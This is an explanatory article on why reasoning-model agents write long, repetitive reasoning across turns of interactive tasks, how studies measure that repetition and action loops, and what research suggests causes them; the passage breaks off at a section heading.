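# Long and repetitive reasoning in multi-turn AI agents, and what it costs when they are evaluated

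## What does a reasoning model do at each turn of an interactive task?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. When it works through a task one action at a time, such as playing a text game, repairing software or haggling over a price, it usually writes new reasoning before each action. Much of this reasoning repeats what it wrote on earlier turns. The repetition makes the model slower and more expensive to run, and it complicates evaluation.

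Language models read and write text in short chunks called tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words. A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace before its answer, and researchers measure the trace's length in reasoning tokens. OpenAI says a trace can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, depending on the problem. *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use its Claude models, says that in a trace the model restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and drops the approaches that fail. Some restating is therefore ordinary, even in a trace for a single question. Neither company gives developers the raw text. OpenAI reports a token count and Anthropic returns at most a summary, so comparing traces word by word requires a model that exposes them.

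### From one answer to a loop of turns

An agent is a language model that acts on something outside itself, for instance by running a command, clicking a button or sending a message, and then receives the result. The harness is the software that assembles the model's prompts, executes its actions, returns the results and enforces limits. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that any test of an agent tests the harness and the model together. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (MiniMax, 2026) describes agent tasks that run to hundreds of interleaved reasoning and action steps.

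A turn is one cycle of the loop. At turn t, the agent receives an observation o_t, may write a reasoning trace r_t, and takes an action a_t. The environment then returns the next observation, o_{t+1}, and turn t+1 begins. (Some papers shift the numbering of observations by one.) An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the first turn to success, failure or a limit. Only a_t acts directly on the environment, and r_t can affect it only as part of the text that the model reads when it chooses an action.

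Reasoning between actions became a standard technique with *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). *ReAct* used a large model, PaLM-540B, without further training, and gave it a prompt containing a few worked examples with human-written thoughts between actions. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the prompted model's success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of agents earlier researchers had trained on thousands of examples. For question answering, *ReAct* put a thought before every action. For games with many actions, it called for thoughts only at the points that mattered and let the model decide where those were.

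*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputed this explanation, attributing the ALFWorld gains to the close resemblance between the prompt's examples and the task rather than to interleaving thoughts with actions. That dispute concerns prompting, but developers now also train models to reason. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 reason at length before answering. *Thinking by Doing* (Shu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) credits this ability largely to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. Developers cannot switch off the reasoning of several current Claude models.

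Agents built on reasoning models typically reason before each action, though Claude models in their adaptive setting can skip this on a simple request. In *When Should Agents Think?*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that reasoning may not be necessary on every turn, because an earlier reasoning trace may still cover the next few actions. The amount of reasoning also varies widely between models. On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate everyday apps, Cheng and colleagues counted an average of 1,002 reasoning tokens per episode for GPT-5.5 at medium effort and 17,142 for GLM-5.3.

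### Three turns of a text game

The following game is invented. A player must put a clean mug on the desk in the study.

On turn 1, the observation o_1 describes a kitchen with a cupboard, a drawer, a sink and a door to the study. The model then writes a reasoning trace r_1 of about 450 tokens. It restates the goal and breaks it into four steps: find a mug, wash it if it is dirty, carry it to the study, and put it on the desk. It compares the cupboard with the drawer and chooses the cupboard. It then writes a sentence beginning "Wait", reconsiders the drawer, and chooses the cupboard again. Its action a_1 is "open the cupboard".

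On turn 2, the game shows two plates and a dirty mug. The agent writes a reasoning trace of about 200 tokens, in which it notes that the mug is there and needs washing, and then issues the command "take the mug".

On turn 3 the game confirms that the player is holding the mug. The model then writes the trace r_3, which is about 400 tokens long. In it, the model restates the goal and the same four steps in nearly the same words, marks the first step as done, and works out again that a dirty mug has to go to the sink before the study. Its action is "wash the mug".

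The agent has now written about 1,050 tokens of reasoning to produce nine words of commands. The trace r_3 only needed to add to the earlier traces that the agent was holding the mug and that the sink came next.

The detour through the drawer on turn 1 is within-turn repetition, in which a single trace returns to something it has already considered. The return of the goal and the plan on turn 3 is cross-turn repetition, in which a trace restates or re-derives something the same agent wrote on an earlier turn. In an action loop, the agent repeats an action. For example, if the game replies that the tap is dry and the agent issues "wash the mug" again on turns 4 and 5, that is an action loop, whether the agent writes 400 tokens before each attempt or none.

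Agents can repeat reasoning and actions separately or together. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) describes a web agent asked to cut a product's price by 10%. It calculated and entered the correct reduction, but instead of saving the page, it kept cutting the price until step 30. *Progress-Aware On-Policy Distillation for Multimodal Agents* (2026) describes the opposite case, repeated reasoning without a duplicate tool call. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, had to express an inflation-adjusted price ratio. On turn 6, it corrected the direction of the ratio and checked the figure. On turn 7, it wrote "Wait, I'm getting confused", went back over the same interpretation several times, and returned the same result. This is one hand-picked transcript, so it is evidence that the pattern exists but gives little indication of how common it is.

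Evaluators need separate rules to catch repeated actions and repeated reasoning. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which covers agent tests on data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity, flags a "repetitive action" when an agent calls the same tool with identical arguments on three or more consecutive turns, and "stagnant reasoning" when the wording of two consecutive traces overlaps by more than 75%. Because the first rule requires identical arguments, it would miss the price-cutting agent, which presumably entered a new, lower figure each time.

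The two problems can also reinforce each other. *Improving Methodologies* attributes many action loops to agents repeating the same reasoning and so choosing the same action. Yao and colleagues had already found in 2022 that their model sometimes repeated its earlier thoughts and actions and never got out of the loop. They counted this as a reasoning error, a category that made up 47% of the ReAct failures they read by hand on a question-answering benchmark.

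It is useful to distinguish action loops from cross-turn repetition because an action loop tends to lower the score by leaving the task unfinished, while cross-turn repetition may not affect the score. In the mug game, every command is correct, so a grader that checks only whether the clean mug ends up on the desk would give this agent full marks.

### What the model sees on each call

A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so an agent remembers only the text in the model's current input. OpenAI describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless". To get the third command of the mug game, the harness has to resend the rules, the task, and the earlier observations and commands, and the model reads all of it again. Some providers will store the conversation and accept an identifier in its place, so the developer doesn't have to resend it, but the stored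 history still goes into the model's input and is billed.

x_t is the text the model receives at the start of turn t, which contains the task and the history so far, ending with o_t. Whether this text includes the earlier traces is a design choice, and there are two basic policies for building the next prompt.

- Drop: x_{t+1} = (x_t, a_t, o_{t+1})
- Keep: x_{t+1} = (x_t, r_t, a_t, o_{t+1})

Under Drop, the prompt on turn 3 of the mug game still shows that the model opened the cupboard and took the mug, but the four-step plan is gone. If the model needs the plan, it has to derive it again, so part of r_3 recovers missing information. Under Keep, the plan is still in the prompt, and writing it out again adds nothing. The same 400 tokens can be redundant in one harness but not in another, so a figure for cross-turn repetition means little unless the policy is reported with it.

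The defaults have been moving towards Keep. OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 leave out reasoning from earlier turns, while the GPT-5.6 models include it unless the developer switches that off. Anthropic made the same change with Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A researcher who only swaps an older model for a newer one may therefore also be changing the memory policy.

Anthropic uses "assistant turn" to mean everything Claude does in response to one user message, even if that includes thirty tool calls, and the harness must send back every reasoning trace from that turn. In an example from Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows*, the model reasons and calls a weather tool, and the developer's code returns the temperature together with the model's earlier message, including its trace. An older Claude model that discards reasoning from previous turns can therefore still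 read what it wrote three tool calls ago, but it loses that reasoning if the harness delivers each game observation as a new user message.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) built an experiment on this difference in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*. They ran the same dialogues, including negotiations and emotional-support conversations, in two formats. One was an ordinary exchange of messages that omitted earlier reasoning traces. In the other, each remark by the agent was a tool call, each reply was a tool result, and the traces were kept. To separate the effect of using tool calls from the effect of keeping traces, they also ran one of their two models in ordinary conversation with its traces kept.

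The resent history, the new trace and the action must all fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one request. If the trace uses up the remaining room, or reaches an output limit set by the developer, the response can end before any visible text appears. The agent's turn then contains a long trace and no action.

### What an interactive evaluation is

An evaluation gives an AI system an input and grades the output. In a test made up of single questions, every input is fixed in advance. The model attempts each question once, its answer to one question doesn't affect the next, and the grader compares each answer with a key.

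An interactive evaluation scores complete episodes. The evaluator supplies a task, an environment and a harness, and the agent runs until it finishes, gives up or hits a limit. The evaluator can't write the inputs in advance, because what the agent reads on turn 5 depends on what it did on turns 1 to 4. An early mistake therefore affects later turns and can compound. The grader often checks the final state of the environment instead of relying on the agent's account of events. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose closing message may announce a booking, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

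Shu and colleagues set up Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes around a grid, in two forms. In one, the model had to write the entire plan in a single response, simulating every push in its own text. In the other, it made a few moves, saw the new board and continued, for up to 30 turns at the start of training. When the model writes the whole plan at once, a wrong belief about where a box has gone can remain uncorrected to the end. Playing turn by turn lets the model see where the box actually is, but each new turn requires another call to the model and, usually, another reasoning trace.

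Skill at answering single questions carries over imperfectly to multi-turn tasks. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, cite earlier work in which performance fell by an average of 39% across six generation tasks when users revealed the requirements piece by piece instead of all at once. In their own experiments, failed episodes were systematically longer than successful ones because of retries, stalls and back-and-forth. The length of an interactive test therefore depends partly on how the agent performs, unlike that of a fixed set of questions. Long episodes can also reach a turn limit. In the social-interaction tests that Chen and colleagues ran, this ended 24.0% of episodes when Qwen3.8-Flash reasoned before each message and lost its earlier reasoning traces.

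## How repetitive is the reasoning, and how is repetition measured?

Repetition in agents' reasoning can be measured in several ways, each of which misses some kind of repetition. One study found that about 1% to 7% of the short phrases in a trace had already appeared in the agent's earlier traces. In another, one of the two models wrote near-duplicate traces in 55% of its runs. These figures do not conflict, because the first is a share of phrases and the second is a share of whole runs, and the agents were doing different work. Other methods count repeated actions instead of examining the reasoning text, or find the point within a single trace where the right answer appears.

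### Phrases that come back from earlier traces

Chen and colleagues measured phrase reuse in their simulated dialogues. They put each trace in lower case and removed function words, such as "the" and "of", along with common terms from the interface. Every run of four consecutive words in what remains is a four-gram, so a trace with ten remaining words contains seven of them. The four-gram reuse rate of the trace on turn t is:

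R_t = (four-grams in r_t that also occur in r_1, …, r_{t−1}) / (all four-grams in r_t)

A phrase from earlier reasoning counts each time it occurs in r_t. The calculation leaves out the agent's public replies, the other party's messages and the prompt. The average for a dialogue starts at turn 2 because there is no reasoning before the first trace.

The study tested Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash. When they reasoned before each message under the Drop policy, the average share of reused four-grams ranged from 1.17%, for DeepSeek in price negotiations, to 6.59%, for DeepSeek in conversations where it tried to persuade someone to donate to charity. Drop deletes earlier traces, so the models must have generated the repeated phrases again rather than copied them. The rates were lower, at 0.33% to 1.38%, when the same dialogues ran as tool calls and the earlier traces stayed in the prompt.

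These averages may understate how repetitive a long-running agent would look. The dialogues averaged between two and seven decisions, whereas an agent on its hundredth turn has 99 earlier traces in which a phrase might already appear.

The averages also don't show where in a trace the repetition occurs. To check the effect of length, Chen and colleagues recalculated the rates using at most the first 64 content words of each trace. In the social-interaction tests, Qwen's reuse rate was then 8.49 percentage points higher under Drop than in the tool-call format. The Drop rate must therefore have been at least 8.49%, compared with 4.62% for the full traces. The traces seem to be most repetitive at the start, which would fit a model that begins each turn by restating its situation and goal.

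Four-gram reuse depends on exact wording, so it can miss repetition when the agent uses a synonym or changes the word order. It can also overstate repetition when the task forces the agent to reuse a long name, such as the title of an item for sale, because the name raises the rate even if the agent is reasoning about something new.

### Near-duplicate traces

The 55% figure comes from *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), also titled *Improving Methodologies*. Institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Commission took part. In the cybersecurity part, two openly released models, called Model E and Model F, attempted 119 hacking puzzles ten times each with command-line and Python tools.

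The study's "stagnant reasoning" rule, with its 75% threshold, measures the overlap between consecutive traces as a Jaccard similarity. In its usual form for text, this treats each passage as a set of distinct words, ignoring order and frequency:

J(A, B) = (distinct words that occur in both A and B) / (distinct words that occur in either)

Model E met the rule in 55.3% of its runs and Model F in 3.6%.

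The 75% threshold is strict. Two traces with the same number of distinct words must share more than six-sevenths of them to pass it. If a trace repeats every word of the previous one and adds an equal number of new distinct words, the similarity is only 50%. The rule also compares each trace only with the one from the turn before. In the mug game, the plan from turn 1 returns on turn 3 after a different trace, so the rule would probably miss the repetition, but four-gram reuse would catch it.

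The study reports the share of runs that met its rule for repetition, which can make rare repetition look common because a long run has more chances to meet the rule than a short one. Suppose that any two neighbouring traces have a 1% chance of being near-duplicates, independently of other pairs, and that one such pair is enough for a run to meet the rule. A run with 10 pairs then has about a 10% chance of meeting it, and a run with 80 pairs has about a 55% chance.

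Model F abandoned about 40% of its failed runs, while Model E abandoned fewer than 10% and usually went on much longer. Some of the gap between 55.3% and 3.6% may therefore come from Model F quitting early, though this is unlikely to explain all of a fifteenfold difference. A rate per turn would allow a better comparison than a rate per run.

The study's own example shows how hard these cases can be to interpret. On turn 71, an agent wrote that it was giving up because the system did not respond to its tool calls, and on turn 72 it repeated this word for word. The quoted text includes the "give up" command itself, so the rule detected a repeated action as well as repeated reasoning. The system also apparently failed to carry out the agent's decision to give up, so it is unclear how much the agent's reasoning was at fault.

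### A worked comparison

The following traces are invented. Suppose the agent in the mug game first writes:

"The mug is dirty, so I must wash it in the sink before I carry it to the study."

On the next turn, it reaches the same conclusion again in other words:

"Taking a dirty mug to the study would be a mistake, so the sink comes first."

Four-gram reuse is calculated without function words. The earlier trace becomes "mug dirty wash sink carry study", which contains three four-grams. The later trace becomes "taking dirty mug study mistake sink comes first", which contains five. None of the five occurs in the earlier trace, so reuse is 0%.

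Jaccard similarity is calculated here on all the words. The earlier trace has 15 distinct words and the later one has 14. They share seven ("dirty", "mug", "to", "the", "study", "so" and "sink"), so together they have 15 + 14 − 7 = 22 distinct words. The similarity is 7/22, or about 32%, far below the 75% threshold. Neither measure therefore counts the later trace as a repeat, although the agent worked out the same thing in both.

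Now suppose instead that the agent has learned that the tap is dry, and writes:

"The mug is dirty, so I must wash it in the bath before I carry it to the study."

This trace contains a new decision but differs from the earlier trace by only one word. The two share 14 of 16 distinct words, so the similarity is about 88% and the rule marks the reasoning as stagnant. Four-gram reuse is 0% because every four-gram in this short trace includes the new word, "bath".

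| Later trace | Four-gram reuse | Jaccard similarity | Marked as stagnant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion, new wording | 0% | 32% | No |
| New plan, one word changed | 0% | 88% | Yes |

Real traces run to hundreds of words, so a single word rarely matters this much. But the problem remains at any length, because both measures compare words rather than conclusions.

### Repeated actions

Action loops are easier to count than repeated reasoning because it is clear whether a command matches an earlier one. Seah and colleagues counted three identical calls in a row as a loop, and found loops in 28.9% of Model E's runs and 12.4% of Model F's.

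The rule does not depend on what the tool returned. The study gives the example of an agent that typed "HEAD NORTH" three times in a row, which is a loop if the agent was walking into a wall but progress if it was crossing three rooms of a maze.

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *OdysseyArena*, dealt with this by also tracking the state of the environment. *OdysseyArena* is a set of long tasks with hidden rules that the agent has to discover by trying things. In one, the agent must switch on every light in a network where some switches work only when other lights are on or off. In another, it must install compatible versions of software packages. For these two tasks, the researchers calculated a Loop Ratio:

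Loop Ratio = (actions that immediately repeat the same action in the same state, without progress) / (all actions)

The state is, for example, the on/off position of every light or the installed version of every package. Suppose the agent in the mug game opens the cupboard, takes the mug, and then tries three times to wash it under a dry tap. The second and third attempts repeat a failed action in an unchanged state, so two of the five actions count as repeats and the Loop Ratio is 40%. The three attempts also meet the three-identical-calls rule.

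The two measures can disagree. An agent that repeatedly flips one light on and off meets the three-identical-calls rule but has a Loop Ratio of zero, because the state changes with every flip. An agent that retries each failed command exactly once has a high Loop Ratio but never meets the three-identical-calls rule. Both measures miss an agent that alternates between two useless commands. A cruder count by Seah and colleagues would catch it, because they subtracted the number of distinct tool messages in a run from the total, regardless of where the duplicates occurred.

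Xu and colleagues found that models with higher Loop Ratios solved fewer tasks. This does not show that looping causes failure, since a weak model may loop because it cannot find a better action. The researchers also read 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the strongest model overall in their tests. Agents repeated invalid actions in 13 of them, which made looping less common than poor exploration (38 runs) or memory problems (27 runs). Some runs had several of these faults.

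Avoiding repetition does not guarantee success either. Seah and colleagues ran Model E at several temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Between the lowest and highest temperatures, the number of distinct tool messages rose by about 142%, while the average score on the puzzles fell by about 39%.

*OdysseyArena* reports nothing directly about repeated reasoning. Its harness removed earlier traces from the prompt, and at least one of the models, DeepSeek-V3.2, ran in its non-thinking mode. The joint exercise measured repetition in both reasoning and actions, and its figures show that either can occur without the other. Model E met the stagnant-reasoning rule in 55.3% of runs and the repeated-action rule in 28.9%, so at least 26.4% of its runs contained near-duplicate traces without three identical calls in a row. At least 8.8% of Model F's runs contained three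 identical calls in a row but no near-duplicate traces.

Repeated reasoning may explain Model E's action loops, as Seah and colleagues argue. But most of Model F's loops must either have another cause or involve the same reasoning repeated in different words.

### Repetition inside a single trace

None of these measures looks for repetition within one trace. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DyCon*, approached it indirectly, by asking how early the correct answer first appears when a reasoning model works on a single question. They split each trace into steps at its blank lines and had another language model find the first step that contained the correct answer. The measure is:

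r_early = (number of the first step with the correct answer) / (total number of steps)

The correct answer first appeared at a median of 32.7% of the way through the reasoning trace for QwQ-32B and 42.7% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, with a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 in between. In a typical QwQ-32B trace, about two-thirds of the steps therefore came after the correct answer. The position varied widely from one question to the next.

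This measures surplus text, some of which may not be repetition. After the answer first appears, a model may check it by another method or compare it with a rival answer. The judge can also recognise the correct answer as soon as it appears, when the model may still be treating it as one of several candidates. A maths question has one answer to look for, but several actions may be reasonable on a given turn of an agent's episode, so r_early has no obvious equivalent there.

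In extreme cases, a model's reasoning repeats in a loop. *AgentVQA* (Gupta, Konan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions drawn from agent tasks such as web browsing and robotics. It found that GLM-4.1V-Thinking, a small model that reads images, got stuck in "thinking loops". The model scored 35.4%, compared with 36.3% for its non-thinking version. The gap is small and the thinking version did better in two of the five subject areas, so the loops were at most one influence on the score.

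### Does the repeated text change anything?

Repeated wording does not prove that reasoning is wasted. Under Drop, the agent may be recovering a plan it has lost. An agent that repeats a calculation in nearly the same words may also find a mistake the second time. Measuring repetition can also miss wasted reasoning, because a trace with entirely new wording can still have no effect on what the agent does.

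A stronger test is to stop the episode after the model has written its trace, delete the passage that seems redundant, and have the model choose its next action from what is left. Models vary from one attempt to the next, so the researcher has to repeat this many times, both with and without the passage. If the agent in the mug game chooses "wash the mug" in 19 of 20 attempts with or without the passage, the passage made no visible difference on that turn. If the figure drops to 8 of 20 without it, the passage affected the choice, even if its wording was familiar.

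The test can miss delayed effects, because under Keep a passage stays in the prompt and could affect an action several turns later. A changed action may also be just as good as the original, which the test can't detect. Running each version to the end of the episode and comparing success rates addresses both problems but is much more expensive. Either way, the researcher must be able to edit the traces, not only read them.

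For single questions, Tu and colleagues ran a crude version of this test. They made Qwen3-4B-Thinking end its reasoning after the first step by inserting a sentence saying that the reasoning was finished. On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, this shortened the output by 71% and lowered accuracy from 95.9% to 93.8%. On the 2025 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 50.0%. The model could therefore do without most of its text on the easy problems but needed much of it on the hard ones. However, cutting after the first step will often remove the work that produces the answer, so the experiment does not isolate the value of the text that follows that work.

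The *DyCon* method estimates how much reasoning a problem still needs and, when the estimate is low, makes the model less likely to write words that signal reflection. Across six mathematics benchmarks, it cut QwQ-32B's output by between 4% (on a set of AIME problems) and 41%, and accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the original or improved. Even the 41% cut is well below the two-thirds of steps that follow the first correct answer in a typical QwQ-32B trace, so r_early is a poor guide to how much text a model can omit.

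## Why do models write long, repetitive reasoning?

Researchers have proposed several causes, which explain different parts of the problem. Training that rewards correct answers without penalizing length does not discourage long reasoning. Once a model has started to repeat itself, the repeated text makes further repetition more likely, and a failed command left in the prompt can similarly make the next command more likely to repeat it. Reinforcement learning on multi-turn tasks can also lead a model to use stock phrases, although it tends to shorten the reasoning. Most of the evidence on length comes from single questions, and most of the evidence from multi-turn tasks concerns small models.

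### Rewards that ignore length

When developers train models to reason by reinforcement learning, the reward usually depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so a correct trace of 300 words gets the same reward as a correct trace of 3,000.

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, measured how much of a correct trace the model could have done without. They split each trace into N steps, cut it off after step k, and made the model answer immediately. If k* is the smallest k at which the forced answer is correct, the redundancy of the trace is:

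ρ = 1 − k*/N

A 20-step trace has a redundancy of 90% if the model can already answer correctly after step 2. Tu and colleagues looked for the point where the correct answer appears in the text, whereas this test can also detect an answer the model could give but has not yet written.

Across four reasoning models and two sets of maths problems, average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93%. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the median trace needed only its first step. When asked which values of x make log x² defined, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 86 steps. The first was enough, and the other 85 rederived the result from different angles and went through other possible readings of the question. Redundancy was lower on the hardest competition problems, at 46% to 85%.

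These figures probably overstate the waste. The test gives the model a chance to answer after every step and counts the first success, so a lucky guess raises the measured redundancy. A model that needs only one step may also find the question easy. When a different model, GPT-4o-mini, answered from the same shortened traces, redundancy fell to between 31% and 60%. The reasoning model also has no answer key to check when deciding whether to stop. When Zhai and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as two consecutive steps mentioned the same final number, the text shrank by 68%, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5%.

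They explain the redundancy with a simple mathematical model. At each step, the reasoner attempts to make progress, writes idle text, or stops. An attempt succeeds with probability p, and the final answer is correct if at least K attempts have succeeded. Training maximises:

J = P(correct) − λ × E[T]

E[T] is the expected number of steps and λ is the penalty for each step. Zhai and colleagues claim that when λ is zero, no reasoner with a finite expected number of steps is optimal, because further attempts can only improve its chances.

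The proof contradicts this claim. It replaces a reasoner that sometimes stops too early with one that continues until it has K successes. The replacement always answers correctly and takes on average at most K/p more steps than the original, so it is optimal and finite. The claim holds only if the reasoner cannot tell when it has succeeded. Suppose one success is enough and each attempt succeeds half the time. A reasoner that recognises success stops after two attempts on average and is always right. One that can't recognise it is right 97% of the time after five attempts and 99.9% after ten, so another attempt always improves its accuracy a little.

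A model may well be unable to tell when it has solved a hard maths question, but in a multi-turn task it often gets feedback from the environment. In the mug game, the agent learns immediately that it is holding the mug, so it has less reason to keep checking.

Idle text does not affect the reward in this model, so a reward that ignores length allows repetition without encouraging it. The four tested models fit this explanation, but Zhai and colleagues did not train any model with λ above zero to see whether redundancy fell. Researchers who penalise length in training come closer to testing this.

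Length can also be a sign of difficulty. On the competition problems, DeepSeek-R1 was right 93% of the time when its traces were about 250 to 320 words long, but only 44% of the time in the longest tenth of its traces. Qwen3-30B-Thinking was right 84% of the time even in its longest tenth, so its long traces seem to be more a habit than a sign of difficulty.

### Loops that reinforce themselves

A model that is stuck can fall into a loop. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) presents 700 questions designed to provoke loops, including long square roots, logical paradoxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. It distinguishes numerical loops, in which a model repeats digits, from statement loops, in which a model repeats sentences.

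Numerical loops were about as common in reasoning models as in other models, but statement loops were more common in reasoning models. They occurred in 4% to 45% of answers from the 12 open reasoning models and in no more than 3% of answers from the eight base and instruction-tuned models. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the prompts required models to work through every step. On problems from the 2025 AIME competition, the same reasoning models looped in at most 10% of answers.

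Duan and colleagues describe how a statement loop develops:

1. The model reaches an impasse. It can't solve the problem but doesn't stop, and it starts many sentences with words such as "But" or "Wait", each of which opens another attempt.
2. The attempts cover the same ground in different words. The researchers grouped sentences by the model's internal state while writing them, and found that the sequence of groups began to cycle before the wording did.
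3. The wording itself repeats. To predict the next token, a model gives each earlier token a weight, called attention. The weights were highest at the very beginning of the text and over the most recent tokens, which gives a V-shaped curve. Once the recent tokens are all copies of one passage, the model is drawing mainly on the loop. Its predictions become almost certain, and each copy makes the next more likely.

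This would explain why statement loops are more common in reasoning models. They have been trained to express doubt and try again, so they keep reopening the problem when they get stuck, while base models rarely write sentences that do this. Numerical loops can occur without this habit, because a long decimal such as 0.0000… fills the recent text with repeated digits.

The evidence for this account is correlational. Duan and colleagues compared looping and non-looping traces, but they did not alter the model's attention to see whether the loops stopped. They also built a detector based on the model's internal state, which caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before they began, typically about 40 sentences ahead. It raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of traces that never looped. The model's internal state therefore changes before many loops start, though the change could be a symptom of the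 impasse.

### Avoiding the harder step

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) give a different account of how loops begin. They attribute loops to imperfect learning, which leaves a model more likely to restate something easy than to take the difficult step that would move the problem forward.

They tested open models on AIME problems at temperature zero, where the model always writes the most probable next token. They counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained on the traces of QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B looped in only 4%. If the small model had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly, it would loop no more often than QwQ-32B. The small model also looped far more on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%).

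For example, suppose that the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. The student knows how to restate the fact, but it can't tell which of five possible next steps is correct, so it gives each one a probability of 14%. At temperature zero, it chooses the restatement, which has the highest probability at 30%. Restating the fact doesn't help it identify the correct step, so it chooses the restatement again.

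Pipis and colleagues reproduced looping in a small network trained to find its way through a graph. From the start, the route led to a junction with five paths, only one of which reached the goal. The training examples moved forward 70% of the time and jumped back to the start 30% of the time. At temperature zero, the network mostly went back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5% of attempts, compared with the 20% expected from picking a path at random. When the paths were shorter, the choice was easier to learn and the looping almost disappeared.

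Loops also arose when no step was hard to learn. In another version, the training examples chose among the five paths at random and started again after a wrong one. The network learned this almost correctly, but its small biases towards certain paths persisted from one visit to the next. At temperature zero, it therefore kept returning to the same wrong paths and reached the goal only 44% of the time. When the researchers changed the training examples to slightly favour untried paths, the repeated visits stopped and the network always reached the goal.

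The graph experiments also provide some of the causal evidence for self-reinforcement that *Circular Reasoning* lacks. Pipis and colleagues replaced one training example in a thousand with an endless loop between the start and the junction. The network's behaviour early in an attempt barely changed, but once it had begun to loop, its probability of jumping back rose towards 100%. Hard steps could therefore start a loop, and self-reinforcement could keep it going. This was a small network trained on an artificial task, and the researchers do not claim that it captures everything in real models.

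Pipis and colleagues found that larger models in a family loop less, whereas Duan and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and the overall rate of looping, which combines two opposite trends. Among the Qwen3 models, statement loops fell from 10.4% at 8 billion parameters to 4.3% at 32 billion, while numerical loops rose from 18.9% to 26.4%. The fall in statement loops, which consist of repeated sentences, is consistent with Pipis and colleagues' finding.

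Models sometimes loop even when they are not stuck. The Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easy problems than on hard ones, often because they found the answer and then kept writing that they were about to present it. An extra round of reinforcement learning hardly changed how often they looped (43% before and 45% after), while the ordinary Phi-4 model barely looped. In this family, the looping seems to have come from training on written reasoning.

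Higher temperatures removed most of the verbatim loops in the open models, but the small models still wrote longer traces than their teachers. This suggests that loops are an extreme form of a broader problem, in which the model gives too little probability to the step that would make progress.

### Does the same thing happen across turns?

In a multi-turn task, a model might copy its own previous replies. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) reports that each token of a new reply gives extra attention to tokens at about the same position in earlier replies. Training Qwen3-8B to prefer less imitative replies reduced this pattern by 11% and improved performance by about 4%. The training may have changed more than attention, so the result is only partial evidence that copying lowered performance.

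*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) describes models that stick to their earlier reasoning even after a new instruction makes part of it obsolete. They did so about as strongly when that reasoning was bad as when it was good, which is hard to explain if they were repeating only the parts they still needed.

In the simulated dialogues of Chen, Lin and colleagues, agents reused fewer phrases when their earlier traces stayed in the prompt. If imitation were the main cause of cross-turn repetition, they should have reused more. This is a reason to doubt that imitation explains most of the repetition there, although those dialogues also switched to a tool-call format, which may have affected the result.

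### Failed commands left in the prompt

Harnesses usually record a failed command together with its error message so that the model can learn from the mistake. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that this record makes small models more likely to repeat the command. The study tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on simulated tool calls and repairing short programs.

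For a failed command a, Gumaan calculated what he calls the corrective gain:

G = log P(a, before the attempt) − log P(a, after the attempt and its error message)

G is positive when the record discourages a repeat, but it was negative on average for every model, meaning the record encouraged repeats. When the model had to choose among four candidate commands, the probability of the failed one rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% after it. At temperature zero, the models reproduced the failed command exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure.

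Gumaan then separated the effect of seeing the command from the effect of learning that it had failed. In the mug game, this would mean comparing a prompt that ends with "wash the mug" and "The tap is dry" with one that ends with "wash the mug" and a neutral reply such as "Command received". The neutral version produced 83% of the increase. The models responded to error messages in some cases, but the command's wording had a much stronger effect.

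Changing the harness confirmed this. Replacing the failed command with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect and eliminated exact repeats at temperature zero. Telling the model not to repeat the command did not help. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as frequent, because the model received the same prompt as before and responded the same way.

In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) found what looks like the opposite effect in a larger model, Qwen3-8B. They took 300 points from its episodes on CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many tool calls, and either kept or removed the record of the last completed call. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it.

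The starting points probably explain much of the difference. Gumaan created the failing commands by altering correct ones, such as by leaving out a required argument, so the models were unlikely to write them before seeing them. In *DeLoop*, the model had chosen the call itself and would often choose it again if nothing showed that it had already made it. Larger models may also make better use of the record, but neither study varied the type of command and the size of the model together.

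Even with its full history in the prompt, Qwen3-8B repeated an earlier call and got the same result in 29.0% of its episodes. Chen, Singh and colleagues also tried a harness that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result. The model still attempted a call it had already executed in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the block (69.8%).

Both studies measured repeated commands. Keeping earlier reasoning traces in the prompt could lead a model to copy sentences of reasoning in the same way, but neither study tested this.

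### Reinforcement learning over many turns

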